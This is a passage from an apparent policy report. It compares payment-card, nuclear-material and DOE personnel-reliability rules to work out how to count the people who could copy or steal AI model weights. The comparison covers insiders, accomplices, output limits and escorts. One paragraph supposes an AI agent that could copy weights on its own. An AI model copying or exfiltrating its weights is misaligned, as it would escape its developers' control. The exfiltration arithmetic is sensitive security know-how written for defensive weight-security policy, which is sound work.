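Other parts of the standard make it possible to match these accounts to people. Every user needs a unique ID, and the assessor checks that the logs show who took each action. A business may use shared logins only in exceptional circumstances, for a limited time, with management's approval and a way of identifying who did what. The three operators at Ana's company would need separate logins for their daily work. An auditor could then group the accounts by person and count Ana once.

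The PCI Security Standards Council also requires businesses to revoke access immediately when someone leaves, and to remove or disable accounts that have been idle for 90 days. The assessor checks for leavers who still have access by comparing a list of them with the current access lists.

Requirement 7.2.5 covers software accounts separately. At Ana's company, the pipeline's service account would go on a list of application and system accounts, along with training programs and any AI agents that had their own logins. The business decides how often to review these accounts based on a risk analysis, so two developers could review theirs at very different intervals.

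It makes sense to leave these accounts out of a headcount only if no person can use them. According to the glossary, when someone logs in directly to a software account, nobody can trace that person's actions. A developer should therefore count anyone who can log in with the pipeline's account.

### Reading, seeing and copying

Rule 7.2.6 lets most staff reach stored card data only through an application or another controlled method, such as a database function that performs one fixed task. Only the responsible administrators may send the database any query they like. The Council's reason is that misuse of such queries has regularly caused data breaches. A count of who can access model weights needs the same distinction between controlled and unrestricted access.

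An AI developer could make the same division by giving a few administrators direct access to the weights and limiting most researchers to the approved functions that RAND proposed. The number of administrators would then be a reasonable count of the people who can read the weights freely. An auditor could check the list of administrators against the system's settings, which determine who has direct access.

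The requirement to mask card numbers is harder to apply to model weights. Rule 3.4.1 normally lets staff see no more than the last four digits and the opening digits that identify the issuing bank. Roles that need to see more are listed, with the reason for each. Nobody needs to read model weights on a screen, so the closest equivalent is a list of roles that may receive more than the model's ordinary answers, such as the intermediate results of its calculations. Such a list would be useful, but it would do little to identify who could take a copy of the weights.

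A separate requirement, 3.4.2, covers copying. Kandyce Young, a manager at the Council, included it among the main changes in version 4 of the standard (Young (2024), in *Your Journey Through Key New PCI DSS v4.x Requirements*). For 3.4.2, the assessor looks for a list of *personnel*, whereas 3.4.1 calls for a list of *roles*. A role with 40 holders takes up one line on the 3.4.1 list, but the business would need to account for all 40 people under 3.4.2.

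Of the seven rules, this is the most promising for weights. It resembles RAND's cap on the number of people who can copy weights, but sets no maximum. It also connects permission with ability, because the assessor checks both the list of authorized people and that technical controls prevent everyone else from copying. If those tests were thorough, the number of people on the list would be close to the number who could copy the data by that route.

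Requirement 3.4.2 covers only remote access, which is a serious limitation. A technician who removed a drive from a server would fall under the separate rules on physical access. A version for model weights would have to cover copying by any means, and include people who could add themselves to the list of those authorized to copy or switch off the controls.

The rules on encryption keys produce another short list, this one of key custodians. Under 3.6.1.3, a business must restrict access to unencrypted parts of a key to as few custodians as necessary, and the assessor examines the access lists. The Council suggests that the number should ideally be very small but doesn't set a limit. The custodians shouldn't be treated as the only people with access to the weights, because a researcher who never sees the key could still use a program that decrypts the weights for her.

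### What the assessor reports

Smaller or simpler businesses may be able to assess themselves by questionnaire. Security Boulevard's *Which Businesses Are Required to Submit a PCI ROC?* (2026) explains that others need a Report on Compliance, the document that an assessor-led assessment produces. The assessor usually works for a company that the Council has qualified, although some compliance programs accept an assessor employed by the business.

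The assessor first confirms the scope, then tests whether the business meets the rules by examining records, observing people and systems, and interviewing staff. The assessor can check everything or take a sample, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Is sampling allowed in PCI DSS v4.0?*. A sample must represent every variant in the group. The business may not influence the choice, and the assessor must choose a different sample each year. If the business claims to have a standard process but the tests show it isn't working, the assessor should enlarge the sample.

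Sampling is a reasonable way to check whether a process works, but it can't confirm a total. Suppose a developer has 400 accounts in its weight environment and 12 of them should have been closed. If the assessor picks 25 accounts at random, there is a 46 percent chance of missing all 12. Software can check all 400 accounts, and the Council encourages assessors to use it this way where they can, but even a full check won't reveal a person who is missing from the list.

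For each rule, the assessor records one of four findings: in place, not applicable, not tested or not in place. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Report on Compliance Template*, which the Council has since replaced, describes the report as a summary of evidence from the assessor's working papers. Those papers may contain complete lists of accounts. The report could also reveal the size of some groups, because the assessor has to justify the size of each sample. But none of the tests for the seven rules requires a total number of people, and a business can pass with 20 or 2,000 names on its copying list if it can justify them.

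Most outsiders wouldn't see the full report anyway, because the Council lets businesses treat it as sensitive and expects service providers to share a shorter document, the Attestation of Compliance, with customers. For example, AudienceView hosts ticketing websites, and its *Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* (2026) names the assessor, reports one location (a Microsoft cloud region in Virginia), and lists 18 outside service providers. Its description of the company's business and systems doesn't include the number of people or accounts with access.

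In the same document, AudienceView reported that 3.4.1, 3.4.2 and 7.2.6 didn't apply because it had no access to stored card data. But some customers type their card details into pages on its web servers, which send the numbers to payment companies. Anyone who can alter these servers might be able to capture the numbers without being on a list of people who can view, copy or query stored ones. These people are still in scope, and the six-monthly review covers their accounts. An AI developer that adopted only the rules on stored data could likewise leave out the people who run the machines that serve its model.

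Adding a total to the report wouldn't take much work, since the assessor already looks at the copying list. But some people object to longer reports. The PCI Security Standards Council revised its template after feedback that the old one took too long to complete and called for redundant information, according to *PCI SSC Releases ROC Template for PCI DSS v4.0.1*.

### When a business designs its own control

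A business can meet most PCI DSS rules in two ways. Under the defined approach, it follows the rule as written and the assessor uses the published tests. Under the customized approach, it designs a different control that achieves the rule's stated objective. It must document the control, analyze the risk and test that the control works. The assessor, who can't have helped design the control, then devises tests for it.

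This flexibility could improve security. A developer might build hardware that stops anyone from copying weights, which would be better than asking an administrator to maintain a list. But the customized approach can remove the features that make counting possible:

| Rule | Defined approach | Objective under the customized approach |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2.4 | Review user accounts at least every six months | Management verifies privileges "periodically" |
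| 3.4.1 | The assessor checks a list of roles that may see more of the card number | Displays show only the digits that a business need requires |
| 3.4.2 | The assessor checks a list of people who may copy card numbers | Unauthorized people can't copy card numbers by remote access |

The lists under 3.4.1 and 3.4.2 come from the published tests, so a business that replaces those tests with its own may not need to produce the same lists. Two developers could both protect their weights well, but one might have a list of 18 people and the other a technical description of its hardware.

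Readers of the shorter document may not easily see when a business has met a rule with a customized control. The old report template flagged each such rule. The summary table in AudienceView's attestation has a column for compensating controls, which a business may substitute when it has a legitimate reason it can't follow a rule, but no column for customized controls. AudienceView did disclose in a note that it hadn't used any customized controls.

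An AI standard could avoid this problem by letting developers customize their security controls but not the count. PCI DSS already has some requirements that businesses can't customize. For example, one appendix repeats the requirement to review accounts every six months, but without a customized option. That appendix applies only to businesses that a payment brand or acquirer selects for extra checks.

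### Where weights differ from card numbers

A thief can profit from a single card number, and ten million of them, at 16 digits each, would take up only about 160 megabytes. A 1-terabyte model is more than 6,000 times as large, and a thousandth of it would probably be useless to a thief. Limits on output are therefore much more effective for weights than for card numbers. Under RAND's example quota of 1 GB a month, one person could take all ten million card numbers in the first month but would need decades to take the model.

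PCI DSS rightly covers everyone who can see even a single card number. A count of people with access to model weights should focus on those who can move a very large file, or a useful part of it, because a list of everyone who can view a few weights would be long and not very informative. However, a developer can't cancel a stolen model the way a bank can cancel and replace a stolen card number.

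Businesses can also reduce their exposure by holding less card data. The Council advises them to delete what they don't need and keep the rest in as few places as possible, and AudienceView stores no full card numbers. An AI developer can delete stray copies of a model's weights, but it needs the weights to run the model. It also can't keep them encrypted between occasional uses, as a shop might with last month's payments, because a popular model runs all day on many machines. The weight environment therefore has to include those machines and the people who control them.

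Researchers write their own code, which is the hardest difference to accommodate. A call-center clerk uses a payment application written by somebody else, and it limits what she can see. A researcher may run a new program every hour on machines that hold the weights. Under 7.2.6, the researcher could look like an ordinary user because she reaches the weights through software. But if she can make that software save the weights to a file, she has as much access to them as an administrator.

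A developer would therefore have to sort its staff by what each interface allows, not by whether they use "an application". A researcher limited to functions that can't release the weights would be like the clerk, and one who can run any code without a limit on its output would belong with the people who have direct access. If a researcher's code runs behind an output limit, the developer would have to test how much of the model the researcher could take out before deciding which group they belong in.

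## US nuclear rules: jobs from which material could be stolen

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants, requires companies with enough weapons-usable material to identify every job from which someone could steal it. A guard's job belongs on the list even if she has no permission to handle the material. The rule depends on what a disloyal worker could do, whereas NIST's definition of a privileged user depends on authorization and PCI DSS sets its scope around the data. The nuclear rule is much closer to what a count of people with access to model weights should measure.

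The rule is section 11.11 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 11.11). It applies only to companies that have more than a certain amount of material.

### How much material is enough

The NRC's strictest commercial rules cover plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope useful in a weapon. Ordinary power stations mostly use uranium enriched to a few percent, so their fresh fuel doesn't count toward the threshold.

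The eCFR is the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations. The eCFR's *§ 73.2 Definitions* gives this formula for the three materials:

grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

A total of 5,000 or more is a *formula quantity*. Plutonium is multiplied by 2.5, so 2,000 grams of it is enough by itself, compared with 5,000 grams of uranium-235.

Suppose a plant has 2,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 400 grams of uranium-233 and 900 grams of plutonium:

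2,000 + 2.5 × (400 + 900) = 5,250

The plant has a formula quantity, although none of the three materials would reach the threshold alone. If it ships out 150 grams of plutonium, the total falls to 4,875, below the threshold. Splitting the material between neighboring buildings might not get the plant below the threshold, because the NRC can treat nearby locations as "contiguous sites" and add up what they hold.

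A formula quantity is also known as a Category I quantity. Smaller or less enriched amounts belong to two lower categories:

| Category | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235 at 20 percent enrichment or more | Uranium-235 at 10 to 20 percent | Uranium-235 at less than 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2,000 g or more | 5,000 g or more | Never | Never |
| II | Over 500 g, under 2,000 g | Over 1,000 g, under 5,000 g | 10,000 g or more | Never |
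| III | Over 15 g, up to 500 g | Over 15 g, up to 1,000 g | Over 1,000 g, under 10,000 g | 10,000 g or more |

The form of the material can matter more than the amount. A tonne of uranium-235 at 19 percent enrichment is in Category II, while 5 kilograms at 20 percent is in Category I. The NRC's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002) uses the same Category I thresholds in its rules for tracking material. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, an international treaty, also has three categories with similar amounts.

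Each category has its own protection rules. For one uranium-enrichment company, the eCFR's *Subpart E* lists seven sections on the physical security of Category I material and two for Category II.

The category of a plant's material determines whether 10 CFR 11.11 requires the plant to list jobs, and a separate test determines which jobs go on the list. Once the plant in the example ships away its 150 grams of plutonium, it no longer has to list its chemists' jobs, even though they can reach the remaining material as easily as before.

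### Two groups of jobs

Under the eCFR's *§ 11.11 General requirements*, a company must identify two groups of jobs. People need an authorization called NRC-U for any job in which they could steal or divert special nuclear material (the legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium), or commit sabotage that would expose the public to radiation. They need an NRC-R authorization for any other job that requires unescorted access to a protected area, which is an area with physical barriers and controlled entry.

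The NRC-U group has to include at least:

- everyone in the security force
- managers who can direct the guards, change security procedures, direct routine movements of material or direct the routine status of vital equipment
- people whose jobs require unescorted access to the alarm stations on the site
- people whose jobs require unescorted access to the material, or to areas with vital equipment

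Vital equipment is equipment whose failure or destruction could endanger the public through radiation.

These are only examples, so a company also has to consider other jobs. A technician who repairs the detectors at the exit might belong in the NRC-U group even if she never goes near the material, because she could let somebody else carry it out.

The NRC's *Part 11* applies a similar rule to people who move material between sites. Drivers, pilots and escorts of the most strictly protected shipments need NRC-U, as does anyone who arranges the transport or has authority to change its schedule or route. A rule like this for weights would include the two programmers at Ana's company, because they could change where the pipeline sends copies.

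Counting everyone who needs NRC-U would overstate the number of possible thieves, because the group includes people who could only commit sabotage. For example, an engineer who could damage a cooling system needs NRC-U even if she has no way to take uranium. A count of people with access to model weights would have to leave out the part of the rule that covers sabotage, or it would include people who could corrupt or delete a model but couldn't obtain a copy.

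### Theft with an accomplice

The company has to consider whether someone could commit the theft alone, in cooperation with a person who lacks NRC-U authorization, or by directing or coercing somebody else to help.

The part about cooperation covers workers who couldn't steal material alone. For example, a waste handler might be able to smuggle material out of the plant only if an inspector falsified a label. This possible cooperation puts the waste handler's job on the list only if the inspector doesn't have NRC-U. Without a limit like this, the list could cover nearly the whole staff, since almost anyone could steal material with enough help from a trusted colleague.

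But this limit makes the result depend on who already has authorization. Suppose an AI developer has a rule with the same wording. Either of two programmers can change the pipeline that copies the weights, but only after a release manager approves the change. Stealing the weights would therefore take the release manager and at least one programmer. If the developer authorizes the release manager first, the programmers have no unauthorized accomplice who could approve the change, so only she needs authorization. If it authorizes both programmers first, only those two need it. A cautious developer might authorize all three.

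Three developers with identical systems could therefore report one, two or three people. The nuclear rule reduces this problem by naming many jobs that always count, and the NRC can settle disputes about the rest. A rule for weights could avoid the problem by including both members of any pair who could steal the weights only by working together, whatever their authorizations. All three people would then count. A marketing employee who offered to help Ana would not count, because Ana can take the weights without help.

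The part about directing and coercing applies even if the person being directed or coerced has NRC-U. RAND left open whether to count a manager who can order a subordinate to fetch the weights. Under this rule, she would count if the order could work. Coercion is harder to judge because anybody could threaten a colleague, so it seems sensible to count only people whose jobs give them unusual power over others, but the rule doesn't specify such a limit.

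### Unescorted access

Both groups depend on the term "unescorted access", which the rule doesn't define. The term's footnote in the NRC's *§ 11.11 General requirements* only preserves a separate duty to have ways of observing people in areas that contain material, so a worker can be unescorted and still under observation.

The eCFR entry for "authorized individual" comes closest to a definition. It covers anyone the company has designated in writing to watch over or control the material, or to have unescorted access to the areas where the company uses or stores it. The person may be an employee, student, consultant or agent of the company.

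The written designation adds permission to a rule that is mainly about ability. It is good evidence that someone who enters the vault every day belongs on the list, but the company can't use it to identify someone who has found a way in without one, and has to rely instead on the broader test of who could steal material.

The eCFR's *§ 73.46 Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* requires at least three physical barriers between outsiders and the most sensitive material. Only authorized people who need access for their work may enter the innermost areas unescorted, and any access to an area with material must involve at least two people.

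A two-person rule doesn't reduce the number of people who need NRC-U authorization, because everyone with unescorted access to the material still needs it. This is an advantage for counting access to weights. If a developer required two researchers to be present whenever anyone worked with the weights, no one might be able to steal them alone, but two dishonest researchers could still take a copy together. A count modeled on the nuclear rule would include every researcher who could be one of the pair.

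Outsiders can also count, since the NRC's *§ 11.3 Scope* covers contractors, consultants and job applicants as well as employees. A non-employee who often needs to enter for long periods can get a picture badge marked "Non-employee—no escort required". By contrast, another section of the eCFR requires an escort for drivers of delivery and service vehicles the whole time they are inside. Under the same approach, a cloud provider's technician would count if she could obtain the weights by working on the machines alone.

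### Who approves the list

The company submits an amendment to its security plan describing the jobs, and the NRC determines which of them require NRC-U authorization. Starting 365 days after the NRC approves the plan, nobody may work in those jobs without the authorization, with some exceptions for people whose applications are pending. The original deadline for submitting the job descriptions, 26 December 1985, was still in the text of the rule in July 2026.

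A nuclear company can propose leaving a job off its NRC-U list, but the Commission can disagree. This is a much stronger check than an assessment under NIST SP 800-53, where the organization fills in the blanks itself.

The NRC also reviews each person. An application has to identify the job and cite the company's security plan to justify the level of authorization. The NRC's *§ 11.7 Definitions* requires a Tier 5 background investigation for NRC-U and a less thorough Tier 3 for NRC-R. People normally have to renew NRC-U every five years and NRC-R every ten. Someone who moves from an NRC-R job to an NRC-U job has to apply for the higher level and describe the new duties.

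The application fee for a new investigation is the cost of the investigation plus 90.2 percent of that cost for the NRC's processing. If an investigation cost $5,000, the fee would be $9,510. Similar fees would give an AI developer a reason to remove access that people didn't need, but also a reason to argue that some jobs didn't belong on the list, which makes outside approval more important.

The rule also has several exceptions:

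| Exception | Effect on a count |
|---|---|
| Research reactors and other non-power reactors, with the storage of their fuel | Their jobs don't go on the list |
| Plants where the company has only certain irradiated material | Their jobs don't go on the list |
| People who were already in the job on 28 October 1985 and have applied | They can work without the authorization while they wait |
| People with a lower NRC authorization or an equivalent federal clearance who have applied | They can start while they wait |
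| Anyone to whom the Commission grants a specific exemption | Depends on the exemption, which must not create an undue risk to national defense and security |

The exceptions for pending applications mean that the number of people with NRC-U can be smaller than the number of people doing NRC-U jobs.

Nuclear plants often hire guards from outside companies, much as AI developers rent machines from cloud providers. The contract must make clear that the plant remains responsible to the NRC, and that the NRC may inspect and copy the required records whichever company keeps them. AI developers could put similar terms in their cloud contracts so that an auditor could examine the provider's records of who entered the data center.

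The public, including journalists and competing companies, can't check the nuclear lists. Detailed security plans for significant amounts of material are Safeguards Information, which companies may share only with people they have found trustworthy and who need to know it. The NRC can still compare two plants' lists. A confidential count of people with access to model weights, made under a published definition, would be similar in both respects.

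The NRC is revising many of its security rules. Its June proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would reduce the security exercises required at Category I plants from four a year to at most three. The main parts it lists for change don't include Part 11, which contains the rule on jobs from which material could be stolen. But the Health Physics Society (HPS 2026) lists Part 11 among the parts covered by a separate proposal on very small reactors.

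The June proposal could also change who needs NRC-R without amending Part 11. It would give companies more flexibility over what qualifies as a physical barrier, and physical barriers define the protected area. If a plant moved its outer barrier inward, some workers might no longer need unescorted access to the protected area, and so would no longer need NRC-R, even though their jobs had not changed. An AI developer could similarly reduce the number of people covered by redrawing the boundary of its "secure network", so a rule on access to model weights should define that boundary as carefully as it defines the jobs.

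### The same jobs at an AI developer

Most of the jobs that the nuclear rules name have a fairly clear equivalent:

| Nuclear job | Possible equivalent for weights |
|---|---|
| Guard | Security engineer who controls access to the storage |
| Manager who can change security procedures | Executive who can waive the approval rules |
| Manager who directs movements of material | Manager who can order copies for a new data center |
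| Worker in the alarm station | Analyst who can switch off alerts about large transfers |
| Worker with unescorted access to material | Researcher or administrator who can read the weights without supervision |
| Person who can reroute a shipment | Programmer who can change where the pipeline sends copies |

A search for logins would miss some people on this list. The analyst who can switch off alerts may have no account that opens the weights, and the manager may never have logged in to the storage. The list also includes researchers who read the weights from ordinary accounts. A developer could leave those researchers out under NIST's definition.

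The nuclear rule's approach may include too many people, because it lists every guard, whether or not that guard could get material out. Applied to weights, it would include every member of a security team, even one who only reviewed employees' travel plans. A developer could solve this by using the table as a list of jobs to examine, then counting only those whose holders could obtain a copy of the weights.

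That requires judgment about what people could do. Suppose an administrator can start copying the weights, but an automatic limit should stop her after 1 GB. She probably couldn't steal the model if the limit works and she can't change it, but she could if restarting the server lets her reset it. Two engineers might reasonably disagree about whether she could until somebody tried it. A worker at a nuclear plant faces walls, searches and guards that an inspector can look at, whereas software permissions can combine in ways that nobody planned. Attempts by outside testers to copy the weights would therefore be better evidence than a written description of each job.

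Somebody also has to decide the cases that testing doesn't settle. The rules for AI developers in California, New York and the European Union don't require a regulator to approve a list of jobs, so each developer would interpret the word "could" for itself. One might exclude an administrator because nobody had ever got past the limit on copying, while another might include one with the same access because somebody might get past it eventually. Their counts would be no easier to compare than counts of privileged users.

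The nuclear rule covers "individuals", so it would also exclude software. If an AI agent could copy the weights on its own, a list of jobs would cover the people who could order it to do so but not the agent. A developer would need to list such agents separately, as PCI DSS requires for software accounts.

### From jobs to people

Many people can hold the same job. If Ana's company hired 30 more operators for its round-the-clock post, 30 more people could take the weights, but the number of jobs would stay the same. Giving each operator a different title would raise the number of jobs without increasing the risk.

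The authorizations come closer to a headcount because the NRC grants them to individuals. But suppose 140 people work in NRC-U jobs. Five of them are still waiting for a decision, and another ten have moved to less sensitive work but still have valid authorizations. There are then 145 authorizations:

140 − 5 + 10 = 145

If the company reported authorizations, it would count ten people who no longer hold a sensitive job and leave out five who do. To find the real total, an auditor would have to match the list of jobs to the people working in them on a particular day. Other nuclear rules require lists of names, which would make this easier.

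Keeping the NRC's two groups separate would still be useful. An AI developer could report how many people could obtain the weights and, separately, how many others could enter the secure buildings or network without supervision. A count of everyone inside a PCI DSS boundary would combine the two groups.

### A formula quantity for weights

A nuclear-style rule for model weights would need to specify which models it covered. Mass is a good trigger for nuclear material because anyone with the right instruments can measure it, and more of the same material is more useful to someone building a weapon. File size would be a poor trigger for models, since a small new model may be more dangerous than a large old one. The trigger would have to depend on what a model can do, and the results of capability tests are much easier to dispute than a measurement of mass.

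Even an imperfect trigger would help if it were the same for every developer. Nuclear companies can't choose how many grams of plutonium make a formula quantity, but the SL5 standard lets each developer designate the models that need the strictest protection.

The rule would also need a second threshold, for how much of a model someone in the job could steal. 10 CFR 11.11 doesn't have one. Once a plant has a formula quantity, the regulation covers any job from which someone could steal special nuclear material, without specifying how much. This makes sense for plutonium, because a thief who took 200 grams on ten occasions would have 2,000 grams. For weights it would be too broad, since it could cover a researcher who could take only a few of a model's billions of numbers.

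A threshold of one whole copy would be simple, but it would leave out someone who could take 95 percent of a model. RAND's advice to assume that a tenth of the full size is enough would be safer, though that assumption is cautious and the true fraction probably differs between models.

Compressed copies create the same difficulty that plutonium does in the nuclear formula, because less of them is enough. Suppose a model takes up 1,000 GB and a compressed version takes up 250 GB. Each gigabyte of the compressed version then covers as much of the model as 4 GB of the original. A rule could allow for this with a formula of its own:

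equivalent GB = GB of the original + 4 × GB of the compressed version

With a threshold of 100 GB, or a tenth of the model, someone who could take 40 GB of the original and 20 GB of the compressed version would count:

40 + 4 × 20 = 120

She would be over the threshold even though the files totaled only 60 GB. The factor of 4 errs in the thief's favor, because compression usually makes a model somewhat worse.

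The comparison with nuclear material fails when the stolen pieces of a model overlap. A kilogram of plutonium adds to any other kilogram of the same quality, but a second copy of the same tenth of a model adds nothing to the first. The developer would have to work out which parts of the model each person could reach, as well as how many gigabytes.

Splitting a model across machines could also affect the count. Suppose a developer divides the weights equally among 20 servers, each with a different administrator. Each administrator could take only 5 percent alone, but any two could take a tenth together. The developer could report zero if the rule counted only people acting alone, but all 20 would count if it also covered pairs.

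The threshold also needs a time period. Someone who could take out 2 GB of the original each week would reach 100 GB after 50 weeks. They would count under a rule that added up what a person could take in a year, but not under one that covered only a month. A year seems the better choice because a thief could keep the pieces and combine them later.

### An escort for weights

A developer that adopted the nuclear rule would also have to decide what counts as escorting someone who is using a computer. An escort in a plant stays with the visitor, can see what she picks up and can call a guard. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve each request for access to the weights. That rule is useful, but it is more like the check at the plant's entrance than an escort, because the second employee doesn't have to stay and watch.

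A colleague who watched the whole session on a shared screen and could end it at any moment would be closer to an escort. She might still miss a theft, because a program could copy the model in the background while the screen showed something else. Copying a 1-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. She would also have to understand the code well enough to recognize a theft.

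Limits on output would help the escort a lot. At the 100 bits per second that Nevo suggested, an hour's session could release only about 45 kilobytes, so she wouldn't have to notice the theft within minutes. But a limit that strict would provide most of the protection itself, and the escort would mainly make sure that nobody tampered with it.

Escorts may work better for physical visits. An escort in a data center can see whether a technician removes a drive, but may not be able to tell whether a device the technician plugs in for a repair is also reading the machine's memory.

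A developer should count escorts, since they could deliberately look away or copy the weights themselves. It could leave out the people they escort only if the escorts would stop a theft. Otherwise, a developer could declare that ten employees were escorting 200 researchers and report only ten people with access. An auditor could check by asking a tester to try to copy the weights during an escorted session. If the tester succeeded, the developer would have to count everyone who worked under the same arrangement.

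## Nuclear programmes that list people by name

The nuclear rule in 10 CFR 11.11 produces a list of jobs, but two other US programmes keep track of individuals. Under 10 CFR Part 37, hospitals and companies with large radioactive sources list everyone they have approved to reach the sources without an escort. Under 10 CFR Part 712, the Department of Energy certifies each person who works with nuclear weapons or the most sensitive nuclear material, and recertifies them every year.

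### The access list for radioactive sources

Part 37 covers large quantities of 16 radioactive materials. It applies to users such as hospitals that perform radiosurgery, operators of machines that irradiate blood, and radiographers, who use radiation to inspect metal parts. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), a proposal to relax the rule, estimates that the changes would affect about 960 license holders. The NRC supervises roughly 180 of them, and individual states supervise the rest under agreements with the NRC.

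The NRC's *10 CFR Part 37* dates from 2013 and takes its thresholds for "category 1" and "category 2" radioactive sources from the International Atomic Energy Agency. These categories are separate from Categories I, II and III for weapons-usable material.

The eCFR's *Background Investigations and Access Authorization Program* requires each license holder to keep a list of the people it currently approves for unescorted access. Before approval, the employee must consent in writing and disclose their personal history. The license holder checks their identity, education, references and up to seven years of employment, and sends their fingerprints to the NRC for an FBI criminal records check. A reviewing official then decides whether the person is trustworthy and reliable. The person must also complete security training before entering without an escort.

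Reviewing officials have to go through the programme too, which is sensible because a dishonest one could approve an accomplice. They can't approve other reviewing officials. A rule for model weights could treat account administrators the same way, since they decide who else gets access.

License holders may approve only people whose duties require unescorted access. If Ana's company kept a list on this basis, she would be the only person on it. The three operators' duties can't require access to the weights, because company policy forbids it, but their shared login still opens the files. A list of approved people undercounts those who can reach the material unless everyone else is locked out. Part 37 therefore also requires license holders to monitor for unauthorized access and respond to it.

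The rule's exceptions could make the list incomplete. Thirteen groups don't need a background investigation, including members of Congress, police officers, emergency crews, drivers who carry the sources by road, and package handlers at freight terminals. A firefighter responding to an emergency could have unescorted access for an hour without appearing on the list.

### Leavers and old lists

When a license holder determines that someone no longer needs access, it has to remove the person's name from the list as soon as possible, and within seven working days. It also has to take prompt steps to keep the person out. Seven working days is usually nine to eleven calendar days, which is much faster than the six-monthly account reviews in PCI DSS. But the seven days start only when the license holder makes its decision. If a manager takes a month to report that a technician has changed jobs,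 the technician could stay on the list for about six weeks without the license holder missing the deadline.

The license holder must keep each old list for three years after replacing it. Under this rule, the NSA would have had to keep its June 2013 spreadsheet of privileged users until at least June 2016.

An organisation that keeps its old lists can also count everyone who had access over a period. Suppose an AI developer has 40 people on its list on 1 April and 40 on 30 June, but 12 people left the list in between and 12 others joined. Then 52 people had access at some point in the quarter. The developer would need to record every change and its date, because somebody who joined in April and left in May would be on neither list.

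The NRC's *10 CFR Part 37 Materials Security Programs*, a procedure for inspectors, covers three areas: background investigations and access approval, the protection of radioactive sources in use, and their protection in transit. Another NRC procedure has inspectors verify that license holders keep old lists on file after replacing them, and that background investigations included fingerprinting. License holders must also review their own programs at least once a year and document any problems. Lists kept for three years may still be wrong, so an inspector needs other records to compare them with.

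The changes to Part 37 that the NRC described in April 2026 would keep the access list but end the ten-year reinvestigations of everyone with unescorted access. According to the NRC, no reinvestigation since 2013 has led a license holder to revoke anyone's access. Perhaps everyone stayed trustworthy, or license holders found problems sooner by other means, or a check of fingerprints and criminal records is a poor way to find an unreliable employee. The NRC expects the change to save about $536,000 a year, or roughly $560 per license holder. The final rule is due on 31 March 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

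### The Human Reliability Program

The Department of Energy runs its Human Reliability Program (HRP) for its own employees and its contractors'. The program includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* requires certification for four kinds of position:

- those that give access to Category I nuclear material, or responsibility for transporting or protecting it
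- those that involve nuclear explosives, or responsibility for working with, protecting or transporting them, other nuclear devices or selected components
- those that give access to information about weaknesses in the protection of shipments
- other positions that could significantly affect national security or cause unacceptable damage, if a senior official approves the designation

Guards therefore need certification, just as they need NRC-U under 10 CFR 11.11. The third group would also be relevant to AI developers, because a security engineer who knows about an unfixed flaw in the weight storage may be more dangerous than a researcher with permission to read a few files.

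The HRP's definition of access is unusually close to what is needed to count people with access to model weights. It includes being near enough to the material to have an opportunity to steal it "in spite of any controls" meant to prevent theft. An AI developer using this wording would have to check whether an administrator could get around a rule against copying the weights, and couldn't leave her out just because the rule exists. The definition also includes any situation that may put someone near the material or in control of it. That part would be too broad for weights, because thousands of people may work near a machine that holds a model without being able to take anything from it.

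Before nominating another position for the program, a manager must consider whether stricter controls would make the designation unnecessary. If they would, the site must introduce them where practicable. RAND's proposal to replace direct access to weights with safer interfaces follows the same principle.

### Certification every year

Everyone in the program needs a Q access authorization, which is a high-level Department of Energy security clearance. Before certification, the site also carries out:

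- a review by the person's supervisor
- a medical assessment, including a psychological evaluation
- an evaluation by management, which takes drug and alcohol tests into account
- a review of the person's security file

Candidates must not have used a hallucinogen in the past five years, and some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph test. Any doubt about a candidate counts against them. The senior federal manager at the site, or someone that manager chooses, makes the final decision. Under Part 37, the license holder's own reviewing official decides.

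The site has to recertify each person at least every 12 months. Anyone who isn't recertified has to stop HRP work immediately, so an outdated entry should last a year at most. This guards against outdated entries better than Part 37's reinvestigation every ten years.

Certification is meant to make each person less likely to steal or damage anything, but a headcount doesn't measure that effect. If better vetting raised an executive's trust in each employee from 98 to 99.5 percent, the chance of a leak in Nevo's group of 50 would fall from 64 to 22 percent. Nobody has shown that vetting has so large an effect, but it would be useful to know how many people on a list had been vetted.

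In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which the program's regulation, Part 712, would expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the department extended it. The department said it would withdraw the rule if it received significant objections by the end of June.

### Approved for access and having it

A person can have approval without access, or access without approval. The HRP has examples of both.

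A supervisor who doubts someone's reliability must stop them from doing HRP work and bar them from areas that hold Category I material, even if they are escorted. This temporary removal is only a precaution, and the person may still be certified while officials investigate. Conversely, when the department designates a new kind of position, people already doing that work may continue before they are certified. They must sign the required forms and complete their initial instruction immediately, but the other checks can come later.

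People also move between sites. Someone certified at one site can work temporarily at another, but has to return to the first for recertification. Suppose a site has certified 500 people, and those who are working elsewhere can't enter it while they are away:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| People the site has certified | 500 |
| Certified, but temporarily removed | −30 |
| Certified, but working at another site | −25 |
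| In newly designated positions and not yet certified | +20 |
| Certified by another site and working here | +10 |
| **People who can reach the material today** | **475** |

The totals of 500 and 475 differ by only 5 percent, but 85 people are in one group and not the other. An auditor who saw only the totals might think the two lists were nearly identical. If 45 workers had been newly designated instead of 20, both totals would have been 500.

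The number of people with access can also depend on how officials handle late security reviews. If someone's review isn't finished within 12 months, the certifying official can either recertify them or remove them temporarily while the review continues. If two otherwise identical sites each had 40 late reviews and made opposite choices, their totals would differ by 40.

A security clearance is an even weaker indicator of actual access. A person can hold a Q clearance without being in the HRP, and a favorable decision on a security concern doesn't entitle them to HRP certification. A count of people with clearances would therefore include many who had passed one of the necessary checks but couldn't enter the rooms where the material is.

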